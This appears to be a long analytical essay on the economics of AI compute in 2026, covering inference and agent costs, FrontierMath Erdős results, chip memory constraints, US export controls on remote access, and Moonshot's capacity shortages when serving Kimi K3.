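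When OpenAI had o1 attempt each AIME problem 1,000 times and ranked the attempts, the score rose by about 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord's rule for longer reasoning traces predicts 30 points, although o1 started too close to 100% to gain much more than it did. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out repeated attempts, so the total returns to inference may be better than his rule suggests.

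### Agents that work in many steps

An agent writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. This lets the model look things up, run code and test its own work. More steps stop helping when mistakes build up faster than the agent corrects them. If each step of an 83-step task carried a 1% risk of an error that the agent never repaired, the agent would complete only 43% of such tasks.

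Moonshot's Kimi K3 took an average of 83 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test requires an agent to search large collections of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. In its article *Kimi K3*, Artificial Analysis reports an average cost of $10.57 per task. K3 generated about 120,000 tokens per task, which cost $1.80 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million. Input must therefore have accounted for more than 80% of the cost, and presumably most of it was text that the model processed again at every turn. Moonshot charges only a tenth of the normal input price for recently processed text, but those charges accumulate over 83 turns.

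### What extra spending bought on open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which about 650 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how AI models did on these 68 and what each solution cost.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* runs each model as an agent with a computer, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. The model must prove or disprove a given statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anyone running the test can therefore make as many attempts as they like and keep whichever passes. Lean also makes the task harder, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

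Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2, in a run that cost roughly $20,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a total cost of over $220,000.

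| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Larger budgets mattered for problems 1, 548 and 571, where every success cost more than $300. Repetition mattered for 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved only once in three attempts, but was unnecessary for 74 and 126. It also didn't help on another 56 problems, where Astra failed all 172 attempts. If Astra had had a one-in-three chance per attempt on those problems, three attempts at each would have solved about 70% of them.

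Epoch AI accidentally tested a larger budget by underestimating Astra's price. OpenAI had not yet published the price, so Epoch AI used GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive. The failed attempts in the main run had actually cost $545 to $572 each, and the whole run nearer $37,000. The extra money produced one more solution, to problem 1 for $405, which Epoch AI leaves out of the official score. Including that solution, Astra solved three problems for about $37,000 and two more for roughly another $180,000. The comparison is rough because some of the later money went on problems Astra had already solved.

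A better model also helped. The older models had the same $300 per problem and found no solutions, although a larger budget might have changed that. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, whether by humans or AI. Many of them had been settled at once that month, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. Because the list combines human and AI work and the costs are unknown, it can't be used to compare budgets further.

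### The same result gets cheaper

A result that is expensive today usually becomes much cheaper within a year. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. That rate is a little over fivefold a year, at the lower end of the 5- to 10-fold annual fall that Epoch AI gives as a very rough general trend.

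Part of the saving comes from shorter traces. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude's reasoning much more concise between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Each token also becomes cheaper to produce as smaller models come to match larger ones, often through distillation, and as serving software and chips improve. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) shows the combined effect across two generations of OpenAI models. With reasoning on, each of the three GPT-5.6 versions improves on the best trade-off between score and cost that GPT-5.5 offered.

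Prices sometimes fall much faster than Epoch AI's trend. In mid-July, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's (2026) Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, at a cost of $0.32 per task. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a chart on which a version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash dated 31 July scores about 50 at roughly $0.028 per task, less than a tenth of the cost. Both costs depend on the prices the companies chose to charge, so the saving in compute may have been smaller.

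Epoch AI qualifies its own trend by noting that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work and seem more brittle. Models below a certain size may also never become strong general agents, however good their training. The cost of useful work may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

Frontier results can get more expensive even while every existing result gets cheaper, because developers move on to harder tasks, which often take more steps. Suppose the cost of any given task falls fivefold in a year, while the frontier moves to tasks that would have cost 30 times as much at the start of that year. A frontier task then costs six times as much as before. Costs did rise with Moonshot's K3, which cost about ten times as much per task on AA-Briefcase as the company's previous model, K2.6, and moved from far behind the leaders to second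 place. Moonshot had raised its price per million output tokens from $4 to $15, and K3 wrote nearly three times as many tokens per task.

Falling costs help a follower, but only after a delay. If costs fall tenfold a year, a lab that can afford only a tenth of the leader's compute per question can match today's frontier result in 12 months. If they fall fivefold a year, it needs about 17 months. This assumes that the lab benefits from the same efficiency gains as everyone else and wants to answer every question at that level, which a benchmark does not require.

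### Tokens and cost per task in Chinese and American models

Chinese models often cost much less per token than American ones, but they can lose part of that advantage by writing more tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index on several models from mid-2026. Prices in the table are per million tokens.

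| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, US) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, US) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, US) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI, US) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

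Fable 5's tokens cost 3.3 times as much as K3's, but running the index on Fable 5 cost only 2.3 times as much. If both companies give similar discounts for repeated input, K3 must have used about 44% more tokens than Fable 5. The same calculation gives roughly 20% to 40% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% more than Opus 4.8. Taboga calls K3 verbose because it wrote about 130 million tokens, compared with a median of 63 million for other models on the index. That median includes much weaker models, and K3's excess over its closest rivals is smaller.

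In Artificial Analysis's own figures, K3 cost $0.94 per task, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Opus 4.8 $1.80. K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but its completed tasks cost only 10% less. By Taboga's totals, the saving was 29%. The per-task figure is a weighted average across the evaluations, which may explain the difference. On the longer AA-Briefcase tasks, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8. It needed 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol.

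K3 was also the slowest model in Taboga's comparison, at 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or Sol. At that speed, the 120,000 tokens K3 wrote per AA-Briefcase task would take about an hour, close to the measured average of 56 minutes. Moonshot is making progress in reducing token use, though, as K3 used 21% fewer tokens on the index than K2.6 and scored 13 points higher.

Costs differ just as much among Chinese models. In June, according to *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1*, GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per index task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote 37,000, but a task cost $0.46 with GLM-5.2 and $0.05 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro uses slightly more parameters per token, so the ninefold gap cannot come from longer answers or a larger model. DeepSeek may handle long inputs more efficiently, accept a smaller profit margin, or both. So cost per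 task is an imperfect guide to how many chips a model needs.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports two arguments that Chinese AI models are efficient. The semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke credits Chinese labs with making attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times less complex to compute. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, says that models such as GLM-5.2 handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models. His figure comes from Larridin's customers, and he adds that American models are still better at the most complex work.

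The most economical model at the top of the rankings in September was American. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost per task, and that it used fewer tokens than any other agent in a separate coding index. In Artificial Analysis's September update, the models with the best score for a given cost came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai, but not Moonshot. Willison notes that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, had the same price per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A shortage of chips gives Chinese labs a strong reason to save tokens, but so far their models have not surpassed the best American ones at doing so.

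The scores that developers publish show little of this. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, and the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that none of them measured token efficiency. Even a lab with few chips can afford such tests. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index on K3 cost about $2,400 at list prices. Epoch AI spent far more on the Erdős problems, $220,000, but that is still close to the rental cost of DeepSeek's small RL run for R1-Zero. A lab can therefore run its model at maximum effort on every test question and publish the same score that a rival with ten times as many chips would get from that model. That score does not include the cost of giving every customer the same performance.

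## Which chips this work needs and who has them

When the United States first restricted chip exports to China, it mainly targeted pretraining, so it limited arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. RL and inference depend more on memory, so whether the shift towards them helps or hurts China depends on which chips Chinese companies can buy, rent or make.

### Why generating text depends on memory

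To generate one token, a chip reads the model's parameters from its memory and performs about two operations with each. It also reads the key-value cache, a stored record of every earlier token in the text. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. A model with 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, can read about 3.4 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes 4.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds.

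The chip wastes less time if it works on many texts at once, because one pass through the parameters then yields a token for each of them. But each text needs its own cache, which grows with every token, so the chip's memory limits how many texts it can work on at once. In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, Somala estimates that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

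In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens with each pass through the parameters, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. A large run also divides the work among thousands of chips, which have to combine their results at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, that can mean exchanging about 2 TB of numbers each time, and the chips sit idle if the links between them are slow.

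Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American limits. It has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so pretraining on it takes more than six times as long. But its memory is larger and faster. The table below gives an idealised example of an 8-billion-parameter model generating rollouts of 14,336 tokens, the limit Khatri and colleagues used. The example assumes that each token adds 0.125 megabytes to the cache and that only memory and arithmetic limit the chip's speed.

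| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 990 | 148 |
| Full-length rollouts that fit in memory | 35 | 44 |
| Tokens per second | 1,500 | 1,860 |
| Tokens per second with a cache one tenth the size | 15,200 | 9,250 |

With the full cache, the H20 generates over 20% more tokens per second than the H100. Somala reports a 20% advantage in peak output.

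The last row shows the effect of shrinking the cache. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores the record of earlier tokens in compressed form, which reduces the cache by more than 90%. Both chips can then hold ten times as many rollouts, but arithmetic speed becomes the limit on the H20, so its output rises only fivefold while the H100's rises tenfold. Somala acknowledges that compression makes older chips more productive but also widens the lead of the best ones on short and medium-length texts. Memory remains the limit on very long texts even with compression, and reasoning traces and agent runs are often very long.

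### Running rollouts on separate chips

RL combines both kinds of work. Rollouts took between 49% and over 90% of a training step in the measurements described earlier, and the update took most of the rest. The two jobs can run on different chips. The generating chips need a recent copy of the parameters, and they send back only text and grades, which take up little space. Khatri and colleagues used some GPUs to generate rollouts and others to update the model. They let the generating GPUs run up to eight updates behind, so the two groups did not have to wait for each other at every step.

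A lab with few good chips can gain a lot from this division. Suppose an RL run would need 100,000 H100-hours, 80% of them for rollouts. Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 60% of the H100's inference performance after tuning by DeepSeek, according to Somala. If the lab generates its rollouts on 910Cs, the run needs about 133,000 910C-hours and 20,000 H100-hours, so the lab's H100s can support five times as much RL. The gain would be twofold if rollouts made up half of the original H100-hours, and tenfold if they made up 90%.

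In practice the gain will be smaller. Generation and training software calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can disrupt the training update. Khatri and colleagues calculated the final layer more precisely because of these differences. Using chips from two manufacturers would presumably make them larger.

Large models are even harder to run on weak hardware. At one byte each, the 2.78 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill the memory of 35 H100s or 29 H20s, not counting the cache. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token also has to travel between chips to reach the sub-networks that process it. Generating rollouts with a model of this size therefore requires fast links between chips as well as fast memory.

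### What agents and experiments add

Agent training also needs ordinary servers, because each rollout's sandbox uses a CPU to open files, compile code or run tests. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for K3. If each had run for an hour, all within three months, an average of about 24,000 would have been running at once. Running that many is a large engineering project, but the controls on AI chips mostly don't cover CPUs.

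Training agents also gives the AI chips more to do. An agent that uses tools 83 times, at ten seconds each, spends about 14 minutes waiting. During each wait, the system has to keep the agent's cache in memory, move it elsewhere, or discard it and recalculate it later. Memory therefore limits agent training even more than it limits training on mathematics.

Experiments raise the demand for compute far above what a single successful run needs. At $2 per GPU-hour, each of Khatri and colleagues' 16,000-hour tests would cost $32,000, and their 100,000-hour run would cost $200,000. The models they trained are small by current standards. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. A tenth of that would have paid for about 14,000 of the smaller tests.

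Each experiment can run on its own group of chips, so separate experiments do not need one enormous cluster. A country with scattered hardware can therefore do this work more easily than it can pretrain a flagship model. But it still completes fewer experiments if it has fewer chips in total, and weak chips make each one slower.

### The dispute over the H20

Somala argues that the shift to inference favours China. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Chinese companies also had large stocks of older Nvidia chips, and he suggests that a chip one generation old might still deliver 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance. Many of their clusters had been underused since 2023, when dozens of companies bought GPUs for language models and then gave up. An Alibaba Cloud researcher he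 quotes said that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were really collections of disconnected GPUs. The lack of connections is a serious handicap in pretraining but matters less for answering users' questions.

Somala then argues that if China had 15 times less hardware but ran its models 30 times more efficiently, it could run twice as much inference as the United States. He bases the efficiency advantage on DeepSeek's R1 being about 27 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1. That ratio comes from their list prices at the time, $2.19 and $60 per million output tokens, which are a poor guide to how much computing each model needed. The argument has also weakened over time, because American companies could adopt DeepSeek's published methods, and by September 2026 the most economical of the top-ranked models was American.

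Critics of the inference argument reply that very large models need large, tightly linked systems, and China has few of them. K3's size makes this objection stronger than it was in early 2025. A model with trillions of parameters cannot run on scattered GPUs as small models can, though older clusters remain useful for the small ones. China does have some suitable systems, including one linking 384 Ascend chips that Huawei has sold since 2025, but Huawei cannot make enough of them to meet demand.

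China still struggles to make the memory that inference chips need, which further weakens Somala's case. The H20 was good at inference because Nvidia fitted it with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips. The United States has banned sales of this memory to China since December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers. If inference demand shifts from arithmetic to memory, Chinese chipmakers will need more of the component they are weakest at making. Imported H20s would have helped China, as Somala said, but their reliance on this memory makes Chinese substitutes harder to build.

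### What Huawei and its suppliers can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its Ascend 910C and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. Only about 40% of the 910Cs were usable, though that was double the previous year's share. The Chinese broker Everbright Securities estimated that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly twice its share two years before, according to the Hindustan Times.

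Memory has become a severe constraint on Chinese AI chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei produced in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest used stockpiled memory, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but the Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and cannot buy the best chipmaking machines.

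The bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The shortage could continue even if this forecast is right, because a fall in imports would raise domestic chipmakers' share without any increase in their output.

### Four ways to measure the gap

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. It also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half of the gap between the two countries' models, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. The two figures may come from the same analysis, since four times four is 16. At the growth rate used earlier, 15-fold per year, a ratio of 16 corresponds to a lag of 12 months. The researchers 80,000 Hours cites expect hardware alone to produce a lag of 13 months.

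This ratio compares the chips each country has available at one time. The gap in production is much larger, about 50 to 1 according to the same source. China has made up part of the difference by obtaining American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

A country's total stock of chips can be misleading about what each lab can use, since large technology companies own much of it and a lab like Moonshot has to rent. Company budgets show the resources of individual labs more directly. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Income differs about as much. 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

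Those large companies are quickly increasing their investment. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year before, and Alibaba's was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). But this spending adds compute only if there are chips to buy. The same limit applies in the United States, where Amazon expects to have less computing power than its customers want this year and next.

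### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress estimates that nearly a quarter of China's supply comes from remote access to chips in other countries and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to the Hindustan Times. The rest, a little over half, comes from domestic chips, legal purchases and older stock. The institute projects that the remote share could reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The smuggling estimate is less reliable than the remote-access estimate because smuggling is hard to measure.

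Beijing's own decisions have made renting more important. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, but the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. According to the Hindustan Times, a large number of H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could admit them if the shortage became bad enough. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. These cards fall just below the export limits.

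Renting is especially valuable for training because a company can reserve a large, well-connected cluster of the newest chips abroad, which it cannot assemble from scattered older hardware at home. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200, and the United States bars its export to China.

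### The November 2026 controls

Chinese companies could generally rent American chips abroad until November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls. The agency had said that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

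The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant volumes of compute" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that later starts providing this service needs a licence, and one that provided it before the rule has 90 days to get one. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt.

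Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the data-centre requirement also applies to customers outside the restricted countries who train models for a Chinese company.

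The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch converted the threshold to about 750 H100s.

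A cluster of 750 H100s provides 18,000 GPU-hours a day, enough to repeat the RL run for DeepSeek's R1-Zero in less than six days. Khatri and colleagues used chips about two and a half times as fast, and repeating their whole project on this cluster would take roughly eight weeks. Pretraining a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on, say, 30 trillion tokens would take about two years at 40% of the chips' arithmetic speed. The threshold therefore allows experiments and modest RL runs but not pretraining a flagship model. Because it measures only arithmetic, it is a better guide to pretraining capacity than to how much text a data centre can generate.

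The bureau will consider each application separately, so the rule is not a complete ban. Its legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to control remote access, apparently assuming it needed new powers from Congress. The rule's effect will depend largely on enforcement. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits for AI chips.

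### The first effects

Tencent's executives distinguished between inference and training when they discussed the rule with analysts. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, expected no real effect on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference. He also said the company's more efficient models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Martin Lau, the president, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer. Ganglani quotes him as saying, "It sets everyone back in China."

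This supports Somala's technical claim that weaker chips can handle inference. It gives less support to his view that inference will decide the competition, since Tencent still expects its next model to be late. Mitchell also had reason to reassure investors. A year earlier, Tencent had said that a chip shortage was limiting its cloud growth because it kept the chips for its own use, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*.

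Alibaba was more cautious about its cloud business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the rules would affect products and services in 2027. He suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. He also said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip division, could already support training very large models. But Ganglani notes that Wu expects T-Head to increase production only in 2027 or 2028, so even if the chips are that capable, they may not help much in the coming year. Wu has also said that the company's compute deficit could grow over the next two years.

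The effect on Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is harder to separate from other causes. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately comment. It instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, better design will have replaced a large amount of pretraining compute.

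Moonshot looks more exposed because it rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all overseas access, the usual six months between its major releases could become 12 or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

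These are mostly forecasts, since existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI) quotes two analysts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks measures against distillation will slow intermediate releases first, while limits on rented compute will hit the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems built around its chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

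### Is the ratio widening?

The ratio of American to Chinese physical compute is probably rising, although no consistent series tracks it. Heim's figures from spring 2025 ranged from about six to ten, and the figure for late 2026 is 16, though some of that rise may come from different ways of counting. The gap in production is better evidence. If each country used only its own chips, a production ratio of 50 would gradually raise the ratio of physical compute above 16. China has limited that rise by using American chips, but the new rule threatens the source that the Institute for Progress expected to grow.

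Suppose the ratio of 16 counts rented chips as Chinese and the rule removes all of them. China would lose a quarter of its compute, and the ratio would rise to about 21. This would add just over a month to the lag under the earlier formula. If the ratio eventually reached 50, the lag from hardware would be about 17 months instead of 12. Licences, stockpiles, H200 imports or an increase in Chinese production would soften the loss.

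But the loss will be uneven. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and have first claim on the best domestic ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need new models to keep raising money. If Moonshot, which made K3, released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be three months older on average. That is more than twice the delay that the national ratio implies.

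## Serving agents at scale and what deployment feeds back

A lab needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so a chip shortage that delays the next model also limits how many people can use the current one. That limit is much tighter with agents than it was with chatbots.

### How many tasks a fleet can handle

Take an invented fleet of chips that generates 30 billion tokens a day. The number of tasks it can complete depends on their length:

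| Kind of task | Tokens written per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 30 million |
| Answer with a long reasoning trace | 30,000 | 1 million |
| Agent doing an office task | 120,000 | 250,000 |

Answers 30 times as long cut the number of tasks to a thirtieth. The last row uses Kimi K3's average output on the AA-Briefcase test.

Agents can also use far more tokens than chatbots, because they don't have to wait for a user to read each answer and ask the next question. Someone who asks a chatbot ten short questions a day uses 10,000 tokens. An agent that writes 33 tokens per second, K3's speed in Taboga's comparison, uses about 950,000 in eight hours. The fleet could serve 3 million of these chatbot users, but only about 32,000 people who each run one agent for eight hours a day. If every agent passes work to four subagents that run alongside it, the fleet could serve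 only about 6,300 people.

Even 32,000 is optimistic, since the fleet can serve that many customers only if they work in three shifts around the clock. If they all work the same eight hours, the fleet can serve about 10,500 and is idle for the other sixteen. A lab can fill some of that time with RL rollouts, customers in other time zones, or work that nobody needs until morning.

Batching many users' texts makes much better use of the chips, but each user's text appears more slowly as the batch grows. Batching also helps agents less than chatbots, because long texts take up more memory. In the earlier H100 example, caches ten times as large cut output to about a tenth. A task ten times as long could therefore take about a hundred times as much chip time, so assuming a fixed 30 billion tokens a day overstates how much work agents can do unless the model compresses its cache.

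Caching helps agents more. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, works for 80 turns and adds 2,000 tokens each turn. If the model reprocessed the whole text every turn, it would process 7.9 million input tokens. With caching, it keeps its record of the earlier text and processes only the 178,000 new tokens. At K3's prices, with Moonshot's discount for recently processed text, the input costs $2.86 instead of $23.76. Caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens the agent writes.

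### Kimi K3 runs short of chips

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its apps, its coding tool and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. K3's size already made it demanding to serve. At launch it also used its maximum reasoning effort by default, with less demanding settings to follow, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions Amid Demand* (2026).

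Three days later, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and reserved its compute for existing subscribers. It said that over the previous 48 hours "demand has pushed close to the limits of our current capacity". According to *Kimi K3*, a Chinese news report from that evening, requests had far exceeded the company's forecast, and its annualised revenue had risen more on 17 July than on any previous day. Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. It also planned to sell coding separately from its other services so that it could match compute to demand more precisely. Nathan Lambert, who previously worked on the open Olmo models, noted in his newsletter Interconnects that the API stayed open throughout.

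The Korea Times reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The model's size and large batches could together explain this.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had predicted the difficulty on 18 July, the day before the pause. He thought that K3 had brought China within weeks of the American frontier, but that serving it to millions of monthly users would probably cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy. He wrote that keeping advanced hardware from Chinese labs and cloud providers "degrades their ability to directly serve AI to global publics". If he is right, a chip shortage limits how many people Moonshot can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model.

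The pause alone is weak evidence for Fedasiuk's reading, because any company can underestimate demand for a popular product. Moonshot's similar trouble before and after the pause is stronger evidence. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that API limits tightened soon after K2.5's release early in the year. Some business customers offered spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority.

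In October, Moonshot apologised for limiting requests and for using up customers' quotas unnecessarily after it launched K3.1 Pro. CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* reports that the company restored a quarter of each subscriber's monthly quota and reduced unnecessary subagent calls and output length. Some of the problem was therefore waste, but shortening outputs is also the quickest way to serve more people with the same chips.

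Moonshot grew despite the shortage. Its annual recurring revenue, a projection of yearly sales from current business, rose from $300 million in June to over $1 billion in August, and the company expected $2 billion by year-end, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). At K3's average cost per AA-Briefcase task, $1 billion a year buys about 260,000 tasks a day, close to the capacity of the invented fleet. Moonshot made its forecast before the November rule on rented chips.

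### When other companies supply the chips

Moonshot released K3's weights at the end of July, so other companies can now run the model on their own hardware. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan says that with open weights "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other people have built. This weakens Fedasiuk's argument, which is about what Chinese companies can serve directly. The November rule restricts computing supplied to Chinese companies, so it seems to allow an American cloud provider to run K3 for American customers.

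Companies outside China do use such models. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6 and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many companies, and Epoch AI noted in April that several of the most popular models on it were Chinese. But most Claude users do not go through OpenRouter, so its rankings exaggerate the Chinese share.

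Moonshot may earn little from this use. K3's licence requires a commercial host to make a separate agreement with Moonshot only if the host's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Business Standard's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what those three companies would earn from K3 on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled how to divide the revenue, how to check token counts or who could see the data. Moonshot had signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies.

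A 30% share could still be a reasonable deal. If Google sold $100 million of K3 services, Moonshot would receive up to $30 million without supplying any chips. Moonshot would keep less than $30 million from selling the same services itself if serving them cost more than $70 million. When Moonshot has no spare chips, the alternative is to turn customers away. Outside hosting also leaves Moonshot's own chips free for training. However, the arrangement depends on American politics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which could make American hosts unwilling to sign.

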